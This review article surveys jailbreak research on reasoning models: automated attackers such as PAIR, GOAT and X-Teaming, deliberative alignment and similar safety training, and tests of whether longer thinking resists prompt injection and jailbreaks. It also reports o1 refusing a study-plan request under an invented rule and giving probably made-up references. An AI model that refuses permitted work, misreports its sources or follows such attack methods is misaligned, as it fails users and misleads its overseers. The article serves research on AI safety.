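# Reasoning models in jailbreak defence and attack: safety self-checking and autonomous jailbreak agents

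## Refusals and automated attacks before reasoning models, 2022 to 2024

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A developer can train such a model to use that text to check requests against safety rules, and an attacker can have the model use it to plan a conversation that gets another model to stop refusing. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. By then, chat models had been refusing harmful requests for about two years, and people had been finding ways round the refusals throughout that time.

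### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it gets and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described a three-step method for turning a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

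Refusals come from the same training process. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how this worked for Meta's chat models. The developers gathered adversarial prompts, paired them with safe answers and added the pairs to the fine-tuning data. They then trained a reward model specifically for safety and collected harder adversarial prompts for the reinforcement learning. They also put a safety instruction in front of prompts, collected the safer answers that resulted, and trained the model on those answers with the instruction removed. The model learns which kind of answer goes with which requests, but nothing in this procedure requires it to spell out why a request is harmful.

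In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its output, which they called "shallow safety alignment". On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. The researchers then took the base model, which had no safety training, and started its answers with a short apology and refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and with Google's Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A text that begins by declining usually goes on declining, and a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a refusal the likely opening, without changing the model's behaviour after that.

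To see whether the trained chat models really had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base models token by token, along the text of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $x$ is the harmful request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to but not including token $k$, and each $\pi$ is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. The divergence is zero when the two models predict the same thing and grows as they part ways. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. A few words into a harmful answer, in other words, the safety-trained model predicts nearly what the untrained one does.

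The same researchers measured two consequences of this. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening got longer. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes again at the first tokens.

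The proposed explanation is that people who write demonstrations do not write answers that start to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to practise recovering from. Training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal often made the models more robust. These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety alignment in current models as shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to models generating text consistent with what they have already written, and argues that this also leaves weaknesses beyond the first tokens.

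### Attackers, judges and two error rates

Studies of jailbreaks usually involve an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker is a model or person that tries to jailbreak the target model, and the judge is a model or person that scores the target's answers for harm or refusal. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's task as a search for a prompt $P$ such that $\text{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1$, where $R$ is an answer from the target to $P$.

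An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge used to decide which answers count as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and answers, then compared six automatic judges with the majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% of the pairs but wrongly flagged 16% of the answers that were not jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a classifier that anyone can download, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered it worse to call a harmless answer a jailbreak than to miss a real one. Another team could reasonably have chosen GPT-4 and reported quite different numbers for the same attack.

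Studies usually report the attack success rate (ASR) as their main result. This is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, but definitions of success vary widely between studies. Some count any harmful answer, some count only answers that get the top mark on a five-point scale, and some give the attacker ten tries at each request.

A model can also get a low ASR by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, a routine programming question that contains an alarming verb. Strengthening a model's safety training can make it refuse more of these requests. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Researchers measure it with collections of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as *OR-Bench* (2024) or the older and smaller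 XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

A hypothetical test shows why the two rates should be reported together. Three models each receive the same 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless questions. Model A refuses everything, so its ASR is 0% and its ORR is 100%. Model B gives harmful help 3 times and refuses 40 of the harmless questions. Model C gives harmful help 8 times and refuses 5 of the harmless questions. On ASR alone, A is the safest and C the worst, but C handles 187 of the 200 requests correctly, compared with 157 for B and 100 for A. Readers need both rates to judge whether C's five additional harmful answers outweigh B's 35 additional needless refusals, and that judgement also depends on what the harmful answers contain.

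Real models differ in this way too. OpenAI (2024) reported tests that combined text with images in the system card for its reasoning model o1. The older GPT-4o avoided unsafe output 99% of the time and o1 96% of the time, but GPT-4o complied with only 48% of harmless requests, compared with 96% for o1. Developers were already tracking both unsafe output and needless refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names violation rate and false refusal rate as the two main quantities that Meta optimised in safety training.

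An answer that is not a refusal can still be harmless, for instance because it is vague or wrong. A study that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack will therefore overstate its attack success rate (ASR). *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately for this reason.

### What a reasoning model adds

An ordinary chat model starts answering immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a thinking trace, or chain of thought, in which it breaks the problem down, tries approaches and corrects mistakes. OpenAI trained the o1 models to do this with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

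Users often cannot read a model's raw reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1-preview, gives several reasons for showing only a summary. The company wanted to monitor the trace for signs of behaviour such as manipulation, and it held that this works only if the model can write freely, without being trained to make the trace comply with policy. Because the trace would then be unpolished, OpenAI did not want to show it to users. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

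Developers can vary how much a model thinks. The older control is a thinking budget, the number of tokens the model may use for its reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, part of the Claude documentation, gives a minimum budget of 1,024 tokens and describes the budget as a target, so the model may use fewer. Google Cloud documents the budget as an upper limit for models before Gemini 3. Both companies have since moved to coarser effort levels, and Claude models numbered 4.7 and later do not accept a fixed budget. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "xhigh", depending on the model. At low settings, a model may skip thinking on inputs it finds easy, so a safety result for a reasoning model strictly applies only to the setting the testers used.

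If the first few tokens of an answer largely decide whether a model refuses, a reasoning model's trace can put hundreds of tokens about the request before them. *ShallowDefend* gives some indication of what that might change. It trained a model to write an assessment before deciding, and the effect of the training was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first tokens.

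### Automated attackers, 2023 to 2025

Jailbreaking by hand took creativity and a lot of time. The main automatic alternative in 2023 searched for strings of tokens that would make a model comply. This took hundreds of thousands of queries, and the resulting strings were usually gibberish.

Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a judge's score, and rewrites the prompt. The target receives each version without the earlier ones. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against the open model Vicuna and 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude-2. It relied on three hand-written instruction templates, each built around one approach and filled with examples.

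In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew up a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from social science and had a model use them to rewrite harmful requests. Safety-trained models often refused to do the rewriting, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do it, using 100 to 230 examples. Given ten trials, the method succeeded on over 92% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This result cannot be compared directly with PAIR's 4% against Llama-2, because the requests, the judge and the number of tries all differ.

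Both methods put everything into one message. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over several messages, with the earlier ones in the target's context. Crescendo, described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), starts from something harmless and escalates gradually. Its designers fixed this strategy themselves, first carrying it out by hand and then automating it.

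Later that year a team at Meta built GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), a more flexible attacker described in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024). The attacking model's instructions describe seven known techniques, and it chooses among them as the conversation goes on. Before each message it has to write down an observation, a thought and a strategy. This is also a chain of thought, but the designers scripted its form. The attacker was a "helpful-only" model, trained to assist whether or not a request was safe. In conversations of at most five turns, GOAT reached an ASR@10 of 97% against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo. ASR@10 counts a request as a success if any of ten conversations works. If the ten tries were independent and all requests equally hard, a success rate of only 30% per conversation would be enough to reach 97%, since $1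 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in April 2025, after the first reasoning models, but it has the same kind of design as the earlier automated attacks. It divides the work among four components. A planner drafts strategies, an attacker conducts the conversation, a verifier scores every reply, and a prompt optimiser rewrites messages when the score drops. The planner and verifier ran on GPT-4o and the attacker on Qwen-2.5-32B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The highest success rate was 98.1%, against DeepSeek-V3. A larger configuration, with 50 plans per request and up to ten turns, reached 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

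Some of that success came from persistence. Against one safety-tuned Llama model, increasing the number of plans from 10 to 40 raised the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%. The verifier that steers the attack is also the main judge of whether it worked, so the attack may partly exploit the verifier's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts against a separate classifier and found 84.5% agreement, so the effect is probably not mostly an artefact, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

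### Two expectations of late 2024

The first expectation was that reasoning would make models safer. With o1-preview, OpenAI argued that a model which reasons about safety rules copes better with situations its training did not cover. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of published jailbreaks, OpenAI scored each model against the most effective tenth of techniques for each prompt, and the safety score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for o1-preview. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, GPT-4o refused 7.6% and o1-preview 2.4%, but the full o1 model refused 6% in December 2024. That same month, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall and reason over a written safety policy before it answers. These results came from OpenAI's own tests, and the jailbreaks in them were already known, so they don't show how well the models resist an attacker that adapts to their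 replies.

The second expectation, that skilled jailbreaking would stay laborious, was mostly implicit. Pavlova and colleagues, who called manual testing inefficient and often expensive, wanted automation to cover known risks so that human testers could explore new ones. Building the automated attackers had also taken expert work, whether in writing strategies, fine-tuning a model or connecting several models. OpenAI warned in the o1 system card that the new abilities "could form the basis for dangerous applications", but did not single out jailbreaking. No one tested the assumption directly until 2025, when Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used off-the-shelf reasoning models as attackers with a single set of instructions.

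## December 2024: training models to reason over a written safety policy

OpenAI published deliberative alignment, its method for training a model to reason over a written safety policy, on 20 December 2024, two weeks after the o1 system card. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) summarises a paper by Melody Guan and colleagues, who traced both jailbreaks and needless refusals to two features of earlier safety training. A chat model has to respond at once, even to complicated requests, and it has to infer the developer's standards from many labelled examples without seeing the standards themselves.

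Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, also used written principles. A model judges answers against them, and its judgements replace human ratings. OpenAI objects that the model being trained learns only from these judgements, not from the principles themselves.

### How the training works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. It also needs a set of requests, each labelled with a safety category, and a policy text for each category. The developers put the relevant policy into the system prompt (the instructions a model receives ahead of the user's message) and have the model respond to the request. The model writes a thinking trace that refers to the rules, followed by an answer, so no person writes either.

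Next, a separate judge model, which also has the policy, filters the results. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the judge picks the examples that best follow the policy.

The developers then delete the policy from the prompts. Let $p$ be a request, $s$ the policy for its category, $c$ the trace and $r$ the answer. The helpful-only model produced $c$ and $r$ from $s$ and $p$ together, but supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce them from $p$ alone:

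$$(c, r) \sim G_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s, p) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{maximise } \log G_{\text{SFT}}(c, r \mid p)$$

The model has to learn the policy's rules to imitate reasoning traces that cite them when they are missing from its prompt. Meta used the same technique, context distillation, when it trained Llama 2 on safer answers with the safety instruction removed from the prompt. Deliberative alignment also trains the model on the reasoning that led to the answer. Leaving the policy in every prompt would be simpler, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that long policies slow a model down and that it may overlook the relevant instruction.

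In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers requests without being shown the policy, and the judge scores its answers against the policy. According to BlueDot Impact, the judge at this stage sees the request and the final answer but not the reasoning trace. OpenAI hides the trace because a model penalized for objectionable thoughts may learn to leave them out of the trace and still act on them.

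Reinforcement learning still shapes the trace, because it makes everything the model wrote before a well-scored answer more likely. The earlier fine-tuning stage also taught the model to imitate selected traces. A trace that cites the right rule is therefore partly a learned style of writing.

Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that leave out part of a method to find out what that part contributes. According to the paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, fine-tuning on the traces provided "a strong prior" for safe reasoning, and reinforcement learning then refined that reasoning.

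### Results for o1

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT and XSTest. The o1 models achieved combinations of scores on the two benchmarks that none of the other models reached.

According to the system card, o1 avoided unsafe output more often than GPT-4o on harmful text requests. On a difficult set that OpenAI built, the rate was 92% for o1 and 71.3% for GPT-4o. On toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the rates were 98% and 94.5%. The gains on harmless text requests were smaller. On OpenAI's standard set, compliance was 93% for o1 and 91% for GPT-4o. On XSTest, o1 complied with only four more prompts than GPT-4o, if OpenAI used all 250 in the benchmark.

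These results are from 2024, and developers have since replaced all four models. OpenAI used deliberative alignment across its o-series, including o1 and o3. o1 also differed from GPT-4o in much more than safety training, since it had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in general. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi considered the jailbreak results better than expected but warned of new jailbreaks aimed at o1's chain of thought.

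OpenAI published one trace to show the method working. A user had encoded a request for help avoiding the police and added instructions meant to push the model into answering. In the trace, o1 decoded the request, noted that the user was trying to trick it, compared the request with the policy on illicit behaviour and refused.

### A borderline request

Once o1 had decoded that request, the decision was fairly easy. Requests that look alarming but have a harmless purpose are harder to judge. Suppose a user teaches an internet safety class for pensioners and asks for a sample scam email to show them. The policy in this example prohibits helping anyone steal personal or financial data, but permits material that helps people recognise fraud.

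The model should first identify the relevant rule, here the one on fraud and personal data, and then weigh the context. It cannot check that the user is a teacher, but the class is a good reason to want such an email, and the user has not asked for a working link or named a target. Banks publish similar examples to warn their customers. A dishonest user could gain mainly a polished message that is ready to send.

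Full help would mean writing a convincing email in the name of a real bank, which a dishonest user could send to victims. A refusal would leave the teacher with nothing and prevent very little harm. The best choice is partial help, in which the model writes an email from an invented bank, with no usable link and with the warning signs marked in the text. If the teacher asked only for a list of warning signs, the model should help fully, but if the user wanted a version that gets past a real bank's spam filter, it should refuse despite the story about the class. OpenAI argued that deliberative alignment lets developers specify these boundaries in finer detail than earlier methods did.

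A model can also go through all these steps and apply a rule that does not exist. In one example from the o1 system card, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application. In its trace, o1 reasoned from universities' warnings against using AI to cheat that writing the plan would count as cheating, and it refused. OpenAI found this case with a GPT-4o monitor that checked about 100,000 traces and answers for signs of deception. The monitor flagged 91 cases of invented policies, or 0.09%. This figure does not estimate how often o1 refused needlessly, because the monitor was built to detect deception and OpenAI had measured its accuracy, 92%, on only a small set of examples.

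### Attempts with open models

Other researchers could not repeat OpenAI's procedure exactly because it relied on the company's own data. Some were already working on similar ideas. *Don’t Command, Cultivate* (2024), first released three weeks before OpenAI's paper, used prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to get ordinary chat models to reason about safety.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, trained chat models to assess risks step by step, with no policy text to memorise. The model explores many possible reasoning steps and rates the resulting answers itself. Each answer gets a helpfulness score $H$ and a safety score $S$, both between −1 and 1, and the reward is

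$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S(H + 2)$$

Since $H + 2$ is always positive, every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. A detailed harmful answer ($S = -1$, $H = 1$) gets −3, a vague harmful answer ($S = -1$, $H = -1$) gets −1, and a safe and fully helpful answer gets 3.

With this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 out of 1 on StrongREJECT against two kinds of jailbreak, PAIR and persuasion, which was 0.15 better than the best other training method Zhang and colleagues tried. Simply prompting the models to think step by step improved safety less than it improved general performance. Some of the benefit of reasoning about safety therefore seems to require training but not a written policy.

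Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed research up to June 2025 in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They similarly concluded that leading reasoning models often had safety weaknesses as bad as or worse than those of other models.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, followed OpenAI's method more closely. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and had 40,961 left after removing near-duplicates. They wrote policies for eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and misinformation, each with an objective and rules for responding. GPT-4o sorted the requests into these categories. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each request, with the relevant policy in its prompt. Finally, GPT-4o scored the examples out of 10 for safety, for applying only the relevant rules and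 for sound reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three.

To cut these to 1,000 while keeping them varied, the team repeatedly removed the example $x$ with the highest value of

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = \frac{N_{s(x)}}{N} \cdot \frac{N_{c(x)}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples left, $N_{s(x)}$ the number from the same source and $N_{c(x)}$ the number in the same category. An example from a source that supplied 30% of the set, in a category that made up 40% of it, would have a value of 0.12. The value was zero unless both the source and the category had at least an average share, which protected examples from rare sources and categories.

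The team fine-tuned five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 1,000 examples. DeepSeek had made these models by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. The team did not use reinforcement learning, and training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. The table shows average results for three of the models, each beside the ordinary chat model of the same family and size.

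| Model | Safe answers, chat model | Safe answers, reasoning model | Safe answers after STAR-1 | Reasoning score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2, 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4, 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3, 55.2 |

Before the training, the reasoning models were much less safe than the chat models, so writing a long trace had not protected them. Across all five models, STAR-1 raised the share of safe answers by 40 percentage points on average and lowered the reasoning score by 1.1. Part of the gain was on jailbreaks, with the 8-billion-parameter model rising from 53.2% safe answers to 92.8% on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts.

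These safety scores do not penalise needless refusals. All 1,000 training requests were harmful, so the examples do not teach a model when to help with a request that only looks dangerous. Wang and colleagues found in their own ablations that the policy-based reasoning and the strict filtering both mattered. Ordinary chat models benefited less from the same data and were more likely to lose other abilities.

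### Unsafe behaviour that remains after training

In April 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang published a larger test of how well safety reasoning transfers from one model to another. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as students, giving 42 pairs. The teachers, with the policies in their prompts, wrote reasoning traces and answers for the requests in STAR-1's larger collection. The researchers used a version of Llama Guard to remove unsafe responses and trained the students on the rest. Some results also cover a further stage of reinforcement learning.

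The larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students were not reliably safer. Weak teachers also damaged their students' general abilities. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

Pathmanathan and Huang also tested resistance to PAIR, which succeeded on 68% of requests against the ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 7B and on 18% after deliberative alignment. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell only from 88% to 68%. The two student models had different teacher models, so student size may not explain the difference.

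Many of the remaining failures were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. A student model that answers a request unsafely in three of eight tries will fail a single-try test 37.5% of the time, even though it usually refuses.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the same model before the training. They first used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Qi and colleagues had done for chat models, but averaged it over the whole text. The two versions made more similar predictions on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Comparing the models' internal activations separated the answers more clearly. The measure was the cosine similarity

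$$\text{sim} = \frac{h_{\text{FT}} \cdot h_{\text{base}}}{\|h_{\text{FT}}\| \, \|h_{\text{base}}\|}$$

where $h_{\text{FT}}$ and $h_{\text{base}}$ are the activations of the trained and original models at the last token of the answer. Unsafe answers had higher similarity. Pathmanathan and Huang concluded that this behaviour came from the original model and had survived the training.

They then used the measure as a defence, generating eight answers and keeping the one with the lowest similarity. Compared with generating a single answer, this reduced attack success by 28.2% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts, by 31.3% on WildJailbreak and by 35.4% on StrongREJECT. Choosing the answer the student was most certain of instead raised attack success by 46% to 87%. Selecting by similarity made almost no difference for models with ordinary instruction tuning, which suggests that the effect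 has to do with the safety reasoning in particular.

The defence lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 11.4% on part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss minimal, but many developers would not accept it. Generating eight answers also takes about eight times as much computing power as generating one.

The link between unsafe answers and the original model is a correlation. Safe answers may look less like the original model's output because they contain more of the policy language introduced in training, whatever the source of the unsafe answers. Llama Guard filtered the training data, supplied the reward in reinforcement learning and judged the final answers, so its mistakes could affect the whole study.

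### Whether the trace causes the decision

Guan and colleagues wanted models to be "right for the right reasons", which requires the reasoning in the trace to cause the decision. But a model could also be set to refuse as soon as it has processed the request, and then write a trace to match. Fine-tuning on traces and answers together could teach either pattern, and a judge given only the final answer rewards both equally. OpenAI's ablations compare stages of training, and the tests of o1 against GPT-4o compare two very different models, so neither isolates the effect of the trace.

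There were early signs that a model's reasoning trace and its answer can be inconsistent. In the o1 system card, OpenAI called it an open research question whether traces accurately reflect a model's thinking. In one of its examples, o1 supplied references, at least one of them probably invented, even though its trace suggested that it could not look them up. Pathmanathan and Huang found that their student models often still reasoned about a request before giving an unsafe answer. In 2026, researchers tested the connection more directly by changing the trace, keeping the request the same, and checking whether the decision changed.

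## January to October 2025: whether longer thinking resists attacks

In 2025, researchers studied the thinking trace more simply, by changing its length. If reasoning about a request helps a model resist attacks, a model that reasons for longer should resist more of them. OpenAI published the first large test of this idea, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, on 22 January 2025, a month after deliberative alignment. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of thinking. They requested more reasoning effort, as a user might for a hard mathematics problem, but did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

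### Tasks with a clear rule

Most of the tests used artificial tasks with unambiguous rules. In the simplest, the model received an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the text in the block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. Both tasks test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model should treat only as data. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because the user's own request can be harmless.

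Zaremba and colleagues varied the strength of the attack as well as how long the model thought. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, and more examples make it stronger. The team also built an automated attacker from a small reasoning model, which read descriptions of its failures and tried again up to 25 times. It worked much like PAIR but had no set strategy. A third attack fed soft tokens, which are strings of numbers, directly into the model in place of words. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so the attack mainly indicates the worst case.

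On the arithmetic tasks, the many-shot attack succeeded more often with more examples, but at any fixed number of examples its success rate tended towards zero as the model thought for longer. The success rate of the planted web instructions fell to zero in most settings. Longer thinking also helped against soft tokens in nearly all tasks, though an attacker who used enough tokens still often succeeded.

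One published trace suggests how thinking can help. The prompt contained a block of 22 examples pushing the model to answer 42, along with an instruction to ignore the block. The model considered following the pattern, but then returned to the instruction and calculated 66 × 53 itself.

A little extra thinking sometimes made an attack more successful. When the attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, the attack's success first rose with more thinking and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues believe this is because the model needs some thinking to do the multiplication.

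### Requests that are not clearly harmful

The results were different for requests that a model should refuse. Zaremba and colleagues let their automated attacker freely rewrite harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking, and the researchers found little evidence that more thinking helped.

The researchers attribute this to ambiguity. Each arithmetic task has one right answer, so it is clear whether an attack worked. Many StrongREJECT requests ask for information that has both good and bad uses, and human judges often disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules. The attacker could often find a version of the request that the model's policy allowed it to answer. The automatic judge then compared the answer with the original request and counted it as harmful. A similar problem arose in a separate many-shot test, for which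 the researchers had reworded the requests themselves. The judge marked an answer about how people had plagiarised academic work as harmful, although the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More time may help a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it does not settle what an unclear law means. Similarly, when a request is borderline, such as an internet safety teacher asking for a sample scam email, longer reasoning can help the model weigh the context more carefully, but it does not supply a rule if the policy does not cover the case.

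Longer thinking did help with some harmful requests. When the researchers applied 35 published jailbreaks to 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies, safety scores rose almost steadily as the model thought longer. In a separate test on o1-preview, 40 people wrote their own jailbreaks without knowing how much the model was thinking. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each of five thinking levels, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

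| Thinking level | Success of jailbreaks found at other levels | Average attempts per successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

People still got through at the highest level, but needed about twice as many attempts as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences between the middle levels probably mean little. Expert judges scored these attacks against OpenAI's own policies, so the mismatch that affected the automated test was less of a problem. The results suggest that longer thinking makes jailbreaking harder when the request clearly breaks a rule, but helps much less when an attacker can turn the request into something the rules may allow.

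A later test found that longer thinking can also help a model notice a harmful purpose. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread the pieces of a harmful goal through a long text, so the model had to put them together before it could recognise the harm. More reasoning effort made OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b safer at every text length, although the gains diminished and the cost rose.

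Attackers can also interfere with a model's thinking. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A developer can watch for unusually short traces. However, at all but the lowest thinking level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in typical cases. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Alternatively, confusing inputs may cause both the long traces and the failures.

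### Budget forcing and twelve open models

OpenAI's study covered only its own models and gave little detail on how the researchers had lengthened the thinking. With open models, outsiders can control the length directly, usually by budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. When the thinking reaches a chosen maximum length, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to give its best answer so far. If the model ends its thinking too early, the software removes that marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work.

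This raised the score of the team's own model from 15 correct answers to 17 (50% to 57%) on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end of the thinking too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A model given a budget of 16,000 tokens may therefore not use all of them for useful reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, July 2025) used budget forcing to test 12 open reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The models came from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families, and two had received STAR-1 safety training.

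More thinking generally helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with the smallest thinking budget and about 75% with the largest. When users tried to extract a password from its instructions, it resisted about 60% of attempts with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest. In both tests, the prompt spelled out what the model should do, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the models having more room to recognise and follow those directions. The smallest budget, 100 tokens, also cuts off many traces before the model has finished considering the input, which may partly explain the low starting scores.

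The models' refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget, and the other models' rates varied only slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is the reason, which is consistent with OpenAI's results. But they sent the 450 harmful requests without a jailbreak, so this test measured ordinary refusal, not resistance to an attacker. A model that has never learned to refuse a certain kind of request may use the extra tokens to plan a better answer.

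### Models that are already robust

OpenAI's study also found a clear failure on images. The researchers tested a version of o1 that accepts images on pictures with small changes designed to make models misidentify them. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the changes fooled the model 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of thinking shown.

McDonald and colleagues proposed an explanation in October 2025, the robustness from inference compute hypothesis, which holds that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. A model has to make sense of an input before it can apply a rule to it. In one example, a model with no training on attacked images described an altered picture of a water bird as a person swimming. The researchers then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the object from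 such descriptions alone. More thinking did not make its answers more robust, presumably because the descriptions had already lost the information it needed.

To test the hypothesis, McDonald and colleagues compared three related vision models that had received different amounts of adversarial training (training on attacked images). The attacker had full access to each model and altered an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. These were not reasoning models, so the researchers increased computation by repeating a helpful reminder in the prompt. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed when it could make large changes to the image.

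| Adversarial training | Steps needed with no reminder | Steps needed with five reminders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The reminders made the attack take about two and a half times as many steps against the most robust model and hardly affected the other two. When the researchers allowed only smaller changes to the images, which kept them closer to the training data, the reminders helped the lightly trained model more, raising the number of steps from 18.8 to 27.2. Each figure is an average over only 12 combinations of image and question, so this last gain is quite uncertain.

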